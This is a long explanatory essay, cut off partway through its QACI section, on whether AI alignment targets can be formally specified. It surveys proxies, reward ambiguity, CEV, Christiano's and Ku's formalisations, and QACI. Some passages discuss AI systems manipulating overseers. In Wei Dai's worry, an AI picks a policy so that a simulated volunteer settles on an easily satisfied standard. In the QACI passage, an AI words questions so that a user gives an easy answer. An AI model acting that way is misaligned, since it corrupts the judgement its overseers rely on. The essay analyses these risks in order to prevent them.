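# Can the Target of AI Alignment Be Formally Specified Without Reference to Training Data?

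## What it would mean to specify an alignment target

An AI system's alignment target is what people want the system to track, usually human values or the truth. Naming a target does not define it. Juggins (2025) remarks in *How to specify an alignment target* that nobody opposes fairness or goodness, yet people who describe their values in the same words can hold very different ones. Developers currently get around this mostly by training a system on many examples of good behaviour and relying on it to continue in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could do better by defining the target so exactly that the definition would determine what is right even in situations far from any example.

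### How current systems get their targets

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. At that stage, the model has a good deal of knowledge but has not been trained for a particular task beyond prediction. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

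Developers then apply some mixture of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect demonstrations of good answers and train the model to imitate them. In preference tuning, people choose the better of two answers from the model. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use its predictions in place of human judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task and a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. Developers can also use written principles. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, Anthropic describes training toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and mentions crowd workers who help by selecting the answers they prefer.

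Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert traces in which a person searched the web, found the results thin, and searched again before answering. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma's explanation is that "search again when the results are thin" is a general rule, and no list of demonstrations can cover every case of it. A checking program has a different weakness because it measures only what somebody wrote it to measure. In another of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

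That training score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, which includes a scoring rule, a threshold for acceptable error and a distribution of data. The training distribution, the range of situations from which the examples come, can cause failures even when the scoring is sound. A cow detector that has seen cows only in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. Their other example is a self-driving car trained to imitate people. It can improve its average score by predicting routine driving on wide roads more exactly while getting worse at rare hazards, which hardly affect the average.

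Two kinds of scoring rule come up constantly, reward functions and utility functions. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and people use it to train an agent or to describe what the agent wants. The reward model in preference tuning is a learned reward function. A utility function gives a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. It appeals to people who hope to formalise values because of a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, restated in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). The theorem concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, they do not flip abruptly when a probability changes slightly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion never changes which of the two it prefers, then there is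 a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*. This *u* is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not show how to find *u* for an actual person, and it does not apply to someone whose preferences break any of the four conditions.

### Why examples leave the rule open

Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's ratings. Two numbers describe each job: *c*, the number of items the robot clears from view, and *k*, the number of those items the owner can still use afterwards. Reward function A gives *c* points and reward function B gives *k* points. The owner has rated three jobs. Nobody has rated clearing a desk with eight papers on it when the robot has time either to file five of them or to throw all eight away.

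| Job | *c* | *k* | Owner's rating | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash and put away 6 plates | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fold and put away 4 shirts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shelve 9 books | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Desk: file 5 papers | 5 | 5 | none | 5 | 5 |
| Desk: throw away 8 papers | 8 | 0 | none | 8 | 0 |

Rules A and B both match every rating, but they favour opposite actions at the desk. Under A, the robot bins the papers (8 against 5), and under B it files them (5 against 0). Infinitely many other rules also fit. For any number *w*, the rule *wc* + (1 − *w*)*k* matches all the ratings, because *c* and *k* were equal in every case the owner rated. Binning the papers then scores 8*w* and filing them scores 5, so the robot bins them whenever *w* is above 5/8. A thousand more ratings of plates, shirts and books would not narrow the possible values of *w*, and neither would a test on new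 jobs of the same sort. A single rating of a binned paper would determine *w*, but only because the example has just two features. A real home has many more, and some will have varied together throughout training.

Neural networks have a great deal of this freedom. Levine reports Zhang and colleagues' result that a two-layer network with only 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labels on *n* points in *d* dimensions. A good fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence about what the network will do on other inputs, and a held-out test from the same distribution cannot distinguish two mechanisms that agree on that distribution.

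The effect shows up in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data. They diverged on other data, where models pretrained from different random seeds agreed least. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preference data gave substantially different scores to the same answers, and the differences went beyond a constant offset between models.

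Noise or a shortage of ratings could explain part of that, but the ambiguity can persist even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of inferring reward functions from behaviour, finds that several reward functions typically remain consistent with a source of data even in the limit of infinite data. The study also notes that this is often harmless, since two reward functions with the same best behaviour can replace each other. A robot that never encounters a desk full of papers, for example, will behave the same under A or B. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the system has to act in a situation where the candidate functions favour different actions.

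### What counts as a formal specification

A formal specification of a target is a definition precise enough to settle every case without further judgement, given unlimited computation. Unlimited computation is allowed because a definition can be precise even when its answers are too hard to compute. The rules of chess, for example, settle whether White can force a win, although the game is too large for anyone to search to the end. The instruction "drive safely and comfortably" settles much less, because somebody still has to judge how much discomfort a given reduction in risk is worth.

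*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on safety-critical workflows, separates a requirement from its approved formalisation. The requirement is generally a statement in ordinary language. It need not be computable, and competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets it. The formalisation is a function that takes an input and an output and returns 0 or 1, and it covers only a declared part of the requirement.

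So the hard part is being precise about the right thing. Reward function A is perfectly precise once somebody has said how to count items, but it rewards putting the papers in the bin. Mathematics comes closest to avoiding this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that when the task is to prove an exactly stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, the criterion and the goal coincide. But the formal statement may not match the theorem the mathematician intended. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind.

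### Three kinds of independence from training data

The phrase "without reference to training data" has at least three readings, and people can argue at length about whether an alignment target can be specified this way before noticing that they are using different readings.

A purely mathematical definition, such as that of a valid proof in a given logical system, mentions no data and no particular thing in the world. Someone who had never seen an example could apply it.

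A definition can instead refer to a fact in the world, with data serving only as evidence of that fact. For example, a doctor uses meter readings to estimate a patient's blood sugar, and a faulty meter misleads the doctor without changing the blood sugar itself. "What the owner would want done with the papers if she knew what was in them" also refers to a fact of this kind, though it is much harder to measure.

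Alternatively, the training data may determine what counts as right, in which case the target is not independent of them. For example, a film's audience score is simply the average of the votes, so no vote can count as an error.

A quick way to identify the kind of target is to ask whether the training data could be wrong about it. They could be if the target is a fact in the world. If the data define the target, they can be incomplete but not wrong. The question does not arise when the target is defined purely mathematically.

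The last two readings give different results for the desk. If the target is what the owner wants, there may well be a right answer about the papers that the ratings failed to reveal, and someone could ask her. If the target is whatever the ratings define, there is no right answer until someone adds a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. One such rule is "Take the shortest formula that matches every rating", which is exact once someone has fixed the language for writing formulas. It would not help here, because *c* and *k* are equally short. A formal target can therefore depend entirely on data, and a target can be a fact about the world without anyone having defined it formally.

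Current practice doesn't fully fit either of these two readings. According to Juggins, the developers in Anthropic's early work with human ratings wrote no specification beyond the words "helpful" and "harmless", and the ratings and other training material ended up defining those words. Yet anyone who discards a careless rating as a mistake is assuming that raters can be wrong about what is helpful.

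### Stating a target and installing it

Defining an alignment target does not by itself change an AI system. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, list specification as one category of safety problem, alongside robustness and assurance. Juggins draws a finer distinction, separating the problem of getting an AI system to adopt any target at all from the problem of choosing the target. The question of what a target consists of comes before both. Juggins proposes starting with a rough idea, developing it into a detailed specification that the public can debate, and then encoding it in a form that a training process can use.

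A system can fail to adopt an alignment target even when the target is flawless. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an image classifier for which the rule "white means dog" worked on all the training pictures. It applies the same reasoning to systems that come to pursue their own objectives, which have to agree with the training objective only on the training data. Levine adds that an agent trained on a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own utility function. In goal misgeneralisation, for example, a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues further that nobody may be able to guarantee in general that a complex system will meet even a concrete, fixed target across open-ended conditions of use.

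The definition is still useful because without one, as Juggins notes, nobody can judge whether an alignment technique worked. Defining a target and encoding it also constrain each other. Some targets are easier to encode than others, and a specification that only an unlimited computer could evaluate needs an approximation that takes less compute before anyone can train on it.

### Candidates for the target

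Großmann uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 list of candidates: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily conflict. Suppose a robot's owner tells it to clear her desk. Throwing everything away would satisfy the instruction but defeat her intention, which was to have a tidy desk and keep the papers. Her preferences, if the robot infers them from her behaviour, might also favour throwing everything away, because she has thrown out most of her post unread for years. The preferences she would have if she were informed and thinking clearly might not. It is in her interests to keep the tax documents, whether or not she cares about them. Values, meaning what the robot ought to do by her own moral standards or her society's, would also require it to consider her flatmate, whose letters are in the pile.

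Großmann calls choosing from the list the normative problem of specification and identifies two others. The epistemic problem is finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem arises when the target changes. People's values also conflict with one another, so a single target may not exist.

Truth is not on Gabriel's list, because everything on the list concerns what somebody wants or what is good. Levine distinguishes beliefs, which should be judged by whether they are true, from goals, which should be judged by whether they are good. A delivery drone with a harmless goal will still leave a pizza in traffic if its map marks a highway as the customer's address. For a system whose whole job is to answer questions, truth is the obvious target, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But truth falls under more than one kind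 of definition. Whether a theorem follows from given axioms is a purely mathematical matter, while a patient's blood sugar is a fact about the world. Training a system on answers that raters marked as correct gives it a proxy for both, and raters sometimes approve of falsehoods.

Some writers define values by what people would conclude after idealised reflection, and others write a goal or a safety property directly in mathematics. Those who take truth as the target can define it through a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating initial probabilities on the data. Developers of current systems mostly use data and written principles to set the target, and critics such as Großmann deny that human values supply a single fixed target. They disagree about whether behaviour reveals values and whether a definition framed in one model of the world can refer to the same things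 in another. They also disagree about whether correct feedback in training determines what a system does outside it, and whether the target stays the same while AI systems influence the people whose values it is meant to capture.

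## Defining values by what people would conclude after reflection

The robot's owner never rated a binned paper, but there may still be a fact about what she would say if she knew what was in the pile and had time to think. Indirect normativity makes facts of this kind the target. Its supporters specify a procedure for finding what is good, rather than a list of what is good. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of working out what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

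The argument for this approach starts from the problem that a list of human values would leave too much out. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, pictures human values as a sum, *U*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + …, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. If programmers copy ten of these terms into an AI, the copies will be rough, but the bigger problem is that the AI will completely ignore *U*₁₁ through *U*₂₄₅. It might sacrifice people's liberty to keep them from harm, because liberty was not among the ten. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also start from the difficulty of specifying human values and turn to theories of ideal preference.

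A list also locks in the moral opinions of whoever wrote it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the same proposal, imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to give it a question whose answer could improve on their own views. People who disagree about the answer may still agree on the question, just as two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass can agree on an experiment to measure it.

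The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "indirect normativity", develops the idea in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that people should leave whatever they can to a superintelligence, because it would probably be right more often than they are on most subjects. People would still have to choose the question it answers. One option is to ask what humanity would want after reflection. Another is to have the AI do whatever is morally right, but if the correct moral theory counted only pleasure, this could mean replacing people with whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom also considers a compromise in which the AI takes only morally permissible actions and chooses among them by what humanity would want.

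### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. Anyone who gives him box B has, in effect, predicted what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to all of humanity and to changes much larger than learning one missing fact. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured in each other's company. The clause about the people we wished we were covers cases like Fred's urge to murder Steve. If Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the murder is not part of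 his volition.

Three measures limit how far an AI should trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, and it weighs the strength of those wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need far more agreement to steer people toward a particular future than to prevent one. For example, if our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that would be a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but a poor reason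 to fill people's lives with it.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is only a starting point, since the AI would first work out whether people would want a different procedure, or no such AI at all. If they would, it would replace itself or shut down.

CEV is not a formal specification. Yudkowsky calls its three measures ad hoc and describes the central computation as "something complicated". The later Arbital article says that even "know more" is complicated and value-laden, and that programmers might have to teach an AI to understand what they mean before they could give it CEV as a goal. Partly for that reason, it advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI.

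Arbital also addresses conflicts between people's extrapolated wishes. The AI should act where those wishes agree, such as by protecting everyone from being killed, and leave people to make their own choices where they conflict, such as over pizza toppings. Some conflicts are within one person. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions has circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. Arbital answers that one can still help by offering all three at once, or at least by making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. That is sensible, but different ways of helping can lead to different pizzas, and a formal specification would have to state which one to use.

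Combining different people's wishes is also difficult. Bostrom once proposed a parliament of delegates who bargain, each with a small chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital account, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this proposal. Suppose 1% of delegates genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is worth −100 to its victims, and that any other dictator would give them +1. If bargaining fails, a victim can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 99% would therefore hand over all the resources in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start from that bargaining rule, and that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including Yudkowsky, is not reliable enough to implement CEV.

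### Christiano's formalisation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to state such a procedure exactly. His definition amounts to a program that would print a utility value if someone ran it for an extremely long time. He offered it as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

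The program first needs a mathematical model of a particular human. Researchers put a volunteer in a closed setting and record all the inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and the volunteer's responses *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. Infinitely many programs would reproduce this record but respond differently to further inputs, just as infinitely many reward functions fitted the owner's ratings. Christiano chooses among them by preferring simpler programs. In the most basic version, the model *h* is the shortest program that gives response *y*ᵢ after inputs *x*₁ to *x*ᵢ, for every *i* up to *n*. Given a programming language and a way to break ties, this definition picks out one program, which also responds to inputs the volunteer never received.

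The shortest program might not be a model of the volunteer. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already pointed out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour may consist mostly of that description, which reveals nothing about the person in isolation. If an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person, the shortest program might instead describe that agent, which could then decide what the "person" does after the record ends.

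Next, the definition puts *h* in a hypothetical environment. This environment is also a program, so it determines every later input to *h* exactly. It gives the simulated volunteer a safe place to work, practically unlimited time and enormous computing power. The volunteer could use these resources to run copies of themselves, consult simulated experts or design better ways to think. Christiano reasoned that people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone who has the time and safety to do it.

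When the volunteer finishes, the program outputs a number, *U*. Unlike an ordinary utility function, the program takes no input, so *U* is as fixed as the millionth digit of π. An AI can still have a reason to act because the volunteer has enough computing power to simulate the real world, including the AI, and can set *U* according to how well things go there. The AI's actions are then among the facts that determine *U*. The AI could never run the program, so it would have to estimate *U* and choose the action *a* for which the expected value of *U* is highest. Some estimates would be easy. For example, the AI could guess without a long calculation that a thoughtful person would give a low number to a world where it had killed everyone.

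Christiano describes a simpler form of the idea in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, where *U*(*w*) is how good he would judge a world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection. He then replaces worlds with actions, so that *U*′(*a*) is how good he would judge action *a* to be. Predicting an action's consequences raises disputed questions about probability and causation, which the second form also leaves to the reflection. The reflecting person then has to understand the consequences of actions, but only as well as the AI does, since the AI can't act on consequences it can't anticipate. Christiano was less sure that a powerful AI could be organised around scoring its actions.

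*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, and suggests this may be because consequentialism is the easiest ethical theory to teach a computer. Scoring actions partly answers the objection, because someone could give a broken promise a low score regardless of its consequences.

Even with unlimited computation, the definition needs real data, because mathematics alone cannot pick out a particular human. The record identifies the person whose judgement counts. Unlike a training set, it contains no examples of good behaviour by an AI and needn't mention desks or papers, because that person's reflection is meant to cover the cases nobody has rated. But the record is still part of the definition. If the equipment logs the wrong keystroke, the correct *h* is a program that makes the same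 mistake, even though the volunteer didn't make it. The formal definition uses the behaviour of the shortest program that matches the record, which may differ from what the volunteer would really conclude.

The next section takes up QACI, a later proposal that also runs a hypothetical question past a mathematically defined human.

### Reading values from the structure of a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI relies less on the person reflecting well. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), which introduces the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the physical world, including the workings of every adult's brain. Ku wrote the definition in a little-known programming language based on set theory and had automated tests for about 42% of its procedures. The only part she knew to be uncomputable was a measure of the length of the shortest description,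 for which she proposed a finite approximation.

The code first works out what a brain believes and wants. It searches for a decision algorithm, an abstract system with beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing, together with a function *f* that translates each physical brain state into a state of that algorithm. From any starting brain state, letting the brain run and then translating the result must give the same decision as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms might pass this test, so Ku adds further criteria in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The best algorithm compresses the brain's behaviour well, has coherent probabilities, chooses sensible means to its ends and explains as much of the brain as possible. The section on behaviour and values discusses whether any such method can separate a person's values from their mistakes.

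The preferences that matter most are higher-order ones, which concern what to value and how to decide. For example, the owner may want to throw the papers away but also believe she shouldn't act on a wish that comes from being tired. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would reach if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, without distortions. A distortion is any change in values caused by something other than those better decisions, such as noise or mere association.

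Because brains are messy, Ku's code simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines the continuations' utility functions, rather than reading these standards off and applying them directly. Each continuation's weight depends on how well it satisfied the person's standards, how far it remained the same agent and how likely it was. Suppose, for illustration, that each weight is the product of these three factors and that the person has only three continuations.

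| Continuation of the owner | Meets her standards | Same agent | Likelihood | Weight | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests, then reads the pile | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | keep |
| Stays tired and impatient | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.096 | bin |
| Changes under heavy persuasion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | bin |

If likelihood alone counted, binning the papers would score 0.7 and keeping them 0.3. With all three factors, keeping them gets 0.243 of the total weight of 0.344, or about 71%. The result depends on how one scores "same agent" and "meets her standards", which is why a commenter pressed Ku on how to tell a distortion from a taste. She replied that it depends on the person's own higher-order criteria, and that her theory doesn't specify what those are.

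Finally, the code translates each person's utility function into events in the world and looks for a compromise between them, which Ku compares to a centre of gravity. Another commenter noticed that her utility functions only ranked outcomes. A ranking does not determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said she would have to rank lotteries instead, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

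Ku compared her approach with Christiano's in the discussion of the 2021 talk *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*. A commenter preferred Christiano's definition because it assumes less about what morality is, and also worried about people whose social surroundings make them want to freeze their moral views. Ku answered that this is a bigger problem for Christiano, who simulates the entire person, biases included. A simulated volunteer might stagnate, go slowly mad in such strange circumstances or turn into somebody else. Ku's approach extracts the standards by which people reason, so it doesn't depend on what happens to a volunteer. But a mistake in her theory of values would affect every result, whereas Christiano's volunteer might notice a bad theory and drop it. Ku hoped to add checks that would let the system correct its own theory, but she described these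 as an aspiration.

### An AI that reasons about the definition

Christiano's number *U* depends on a hypothetical volunteer who may be thinking about the AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, worried that this gives the AI influence over the volunteer. If the volunteer simulates the AI to see how it would respond to different definitions of a good outcome, the AI's way of deciding affects what the volunteer sees and therefore concludes. An AI that understood this might adopt a policy that leads the volunteer to a definition that is easy to score well on. It would not need to send a message into the hypothetical environment, because the simulation would reproduce whatever policy it adopted. Dai thought this was a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

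The best reply in the discussion that followed was that the AI has no influence over a volunteer who does not look at it. The hypothetical process should take no input and, in its early stages, avoid running the AI, as a careful researcher would with any dangerous program. The AI should be able to affect the world's score but not the people writing the scoring rule. Dai responded that the simulated researchers might decide to drop this safety precaution once they understood enough.

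The reply works best if the volunteer settles the standard before examining what the AI does. The process has to consider the AI's actions at some point, because otherwise the volunteer's number would give the AI no basis for choosing between them. But the process is safe only if the volunteer settles the standard first, and the definition doesn't require this.

Christiano later doubted whether an AI could use the 2012 definition at all, because an AI could become very good at predicting and controlling the physical world without being able to reason about the output of an astronomically long calculation. His lesser concern was that people in such an alien environment might reach conclusions that real people would not.

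In 2021 he proposed another version, as part of work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. It replaces the enormous calculation with questions about people in possible futures. The AI protects these people and gathers resources for them while they work out what they want. Someone alive now can delegate the judgement to a slightly wiser person a little further in the future, who can delegate it again, and the last person's opinion determines the utility. To estimate that opinion, the AI must predict ordinary human behaviour and the future, which a powerful AI should be good at.

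Dai replied that a long chain might lead to a person in a very unlikely future, which the AI would have had no reason to learn about. Dai also asked how anyone would get a person absorbed in their own life to give an opinion about today's choices. Copying that person into a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the strange environment. In response, Christiano proposed delegating only to people almost indistinguishable from those who will really exist, and asking them only what they want for their own future. If the AI has wasted its early opportunities, it will eventually fail to give them what they want, so that whole course of action gets a low score and the AI should choose another.

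Christiano acknowledged that people may grow wise enough to see that something in their past went wrong, yet keep quiet because a truthful report would lead the AI to choose a future in which they don't exist. He thought it was unclear how to handle this problem, but expected it to be worse for many other ways of defining values. The 2021 version is easier for an AI to use than the 2012 one, but somewhat less precise, because it is no longer defined by code that a computer with unlimited resources could run.

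### Which idealisation counts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a problem that would remain even if an AI could compute any of these definitions perfectly. The procedures are supposed to find a person's values, but different ones would turn the same person into people with different values, and Carlsmith sees no neutral way to choose a procedure.

If a person's values simply are whatever comes out of the idealisation, nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved them. Unlike a human, an AI could have "maximise paperclips" written in a particular part of its code. One could then make it more intelligent and better informed and check that the line of code had stayed the same. But idealisation would be unnecessary in that case, because one could just read the line.

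Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. This "galaxy Joe" says that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but he cannot explain why in terms a human could follow. He may have seen something precious, or he may have gone badly wrong. Carlsmith also gives a more everyday case, a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who reads it will come to believe that it showed them the truth, even though they might have called it brainwashing before they read it.

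A neutral requirement such as full information does not settle which procedure to use, because facts alone do not determine how someone should weigh two things they want for their own sake, and reading the same books in a different order might lead to different values. Using the procedure the person prefers now is also problematic, because people are often torn about procedures, and because it would treat their present opinions about procedures as infallible while leaving all their other opinions open to correction. The remaining option, using the procedure the idealised person would choose, is circular and rules out very little, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might also endorse the brainwashing.

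Christiano's 2012 definition, for example, fixes a volunteer, a moment in that volunteer's life and an environment. A different environment, equally safe and well equipped, might produce a different number. Carlsmith's argument therefore challenges the claim that the result is the volunteer's values rather than one of many things they might have come to value. It doesn't show that a formal specification is impossible, because a programmer can choose one environment and write it down exactly.

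Nobody has established the most hopeful reply, which is that anyone who reflects for long enough reaches about the same conclusions, whatever the procedure. Carlsmith would guess that an individual's conclusions are fairly sensitive to where they start. He partly accepts a more modest reply, which is to tolerate some disagreement. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to devote everything to eating bricks or torturing cats, so even a divided group of them could rule those out. That would support CEV's policy of acting only where wishes agree, but it would leave many cases unsettled.

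In a discussion of Carlsmith's argument, Christiano agreed that defining goodness as what an idealised self would judge good does not really work. He defended the idea as a useful rule for people too busy avoiding catastrophe to do the philosophy. They could move in small steps, each approved by the people at the step before, and begin with obvious improvements such as removing the threat of extinction. He expected the rule to lose its value quickly after the obvious improvements were made, leaving hard questions about which idealisations are best. This defends indirect normativity as a way to postpone a decision, which is a much weaker claim than saying it defines the right answer in every case.

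### Whether the starting attitudes can be trusted

Reflection has to begin with the attitudes people already have, and in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask whether those attitudes deserve any trust. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped human values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no reason to expect that process to track moral truth.

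If the argument is right, it affects several parts of an idealised procedure. It might discredit some of the attitudes the procedure starts from, such as hostility to outsiders. It might also discredit the decision about whose attitudes to include, if an evolved bias leads people to leave out animals or digital minds. The choice of procedure is also open to doubt, since ideas about what makes a procedure fair may have spread because they helped groups cooperate.

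Supporters of indirect normativity can answer that the procedure already allows for this, because people who knew more would know about evolution and would revise their values if the debunking arguments were good. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a moral argument would persuade everyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would include its conclusion. But people would judge the debunking arguments by standards that also have an evolutionary history. More thinking time would not fix a fault in those standards if every line of reasoning depended on them.

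Constructivism, defended by the philosopher Sharon Street, offers a deeper reply. It holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual attitudes, so there is no independent truth for evolution to have missed. Similarly, learning the history of table manners wouldn't show that everyone is wrong about etiquette. Constructivism fits CEV and MetaEthical.AI well, since both treat values as depending on the people who hold them. Dale and Saad respond that constructivism is itself a claim about what morality is, and people could have come to believe it for evolutionary reasons. Debunking can also undermine particular beliefs within constructivism. If someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but the procedure would reject that belief given full knowledge of its origin, then the belief is false by the constructivist's own standard.

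Dale and Saad stress that the standing of debunking arguments is extremely controversial. They don't conclude that AI systems should ignore human values. They want systems to err toward changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because a mistaken change could be catastrophic, while a delay usually would not be. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. This arrangement would work badly where waiting is dangerous, as in highway driving.

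## Goals and safety properties written out in mathematics

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, defines an AI's goal through a question that nobody asks. A person sits at a computer and receives a long file of random bits. If the file had instead contained a request to score the AI's possible actions, the person would have thought about it and saved a reply. The AI's goal is to choose an action that scores highly in this hypothetical reply. Leake and Persson, of the European non-profit Orthogonal, turned the idea into a series of mathematical definitions in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023).

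Their approach, formal-goal alignment, divides the problem into writing a goal entirely in mathematics that would lead to good results if pursued, and building an AI that pursues whatever mathematical goal it receives. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake works on the goal and assumes that someone can build the AI. QACI and Christiano's 2012 definition both rely on a hypothetical person. Christiano represents that person by the shortest program that reproduces a recording, whereas QACI needs no separate model of the person because it describes entire universes and finds the person's reply inside them.

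### The question and the reply

The person knows the arrangement in advance. If the file looks random, they do nothing. If it looks like a question, they have a fixed period, perhaps a week, to think and save an answer. The file is actually random, so they save no answer, but the arrangement still fixes a place and time at which they would have saved one if the file had contained a question.

The whole week takes place before anyone starts the AI. An AI that could question a living user might look for wording that manipulates the user into giving whatever answer is easiest to satisfy. QACI prevents this by fixing the hypothetical question in advance. Leake and Persson suggest the question "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the random file.

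The hypothetical person has only a week to work out what would be good for the world, but their reply can be a mathematical expression that uses the same procedure again. This lets them pass notes to another version of themselves, who gets another week. They can also arrange many of these weeks in a network, so that an accident in one does not ruin the result. Leake sees this as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, and expects a reasonable person to ask for a future in which everyone can reflect on their values, rather than to impose their own tastes.

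### From universes to scores

The definition starts with a set of world-states, each the complete condition of a universe at one moment. Every possible initial state α has a *mass*, a number between 0 and 1 that works much like a probability, and determines how its universe develops. Leake and Persson sketch this with a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum program, including one for our own physics if such a program exists. They weight the *n*th step of the computation in proportion to 1/(*n* + 1)², so later moments get less mass.

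They also need a simplicity prior, a starting probability that favours things with short descriptions. Leake and Persson propose giving an object *x* a mass proportional to

Σ 1 / (2^|*i*| · (*n* + 1))²,

where the sum covers every program *i* and number of steps *n* for which the machine's output after *n* steps is *x*, and |*i*| is the program's length in bits. A program that is one bit longer therefore contributes a quarter as much, and slow programs contribute less than fast ones.

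The next step is to locate a particular string of bits *b*, such as the random file, in a universe described only at the level of its physics. The definition considers every pair of programs *f* and *g*. Program *f* splits a world-state ω into the string and everything else, so that *f*(ω) = (*b*, τ). Program *g* reassembles a world-state from these two parts. The pair counts only if *f*(*g*(*b*′, τ)) = (*b*′, τ) for every other string *b*′ of the same length, meaning that if *g* puts a different string into the world, *f* extracts that string. For example, *f* might read a certain range of a laptop's memory and *g* might write to it. A pair gets more mass if its programs are simple and fast, and if the altered worlds have nearly the same past as the original.

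Once the random question *q* has been located, *g*(*q*′, τ) is the world in which the file contained *q*′ instead. *QACI*, a post about locating strings, suggests that if quantum randomness produced the file, this world might be another branch of quantum history in which the random bits came out differently.

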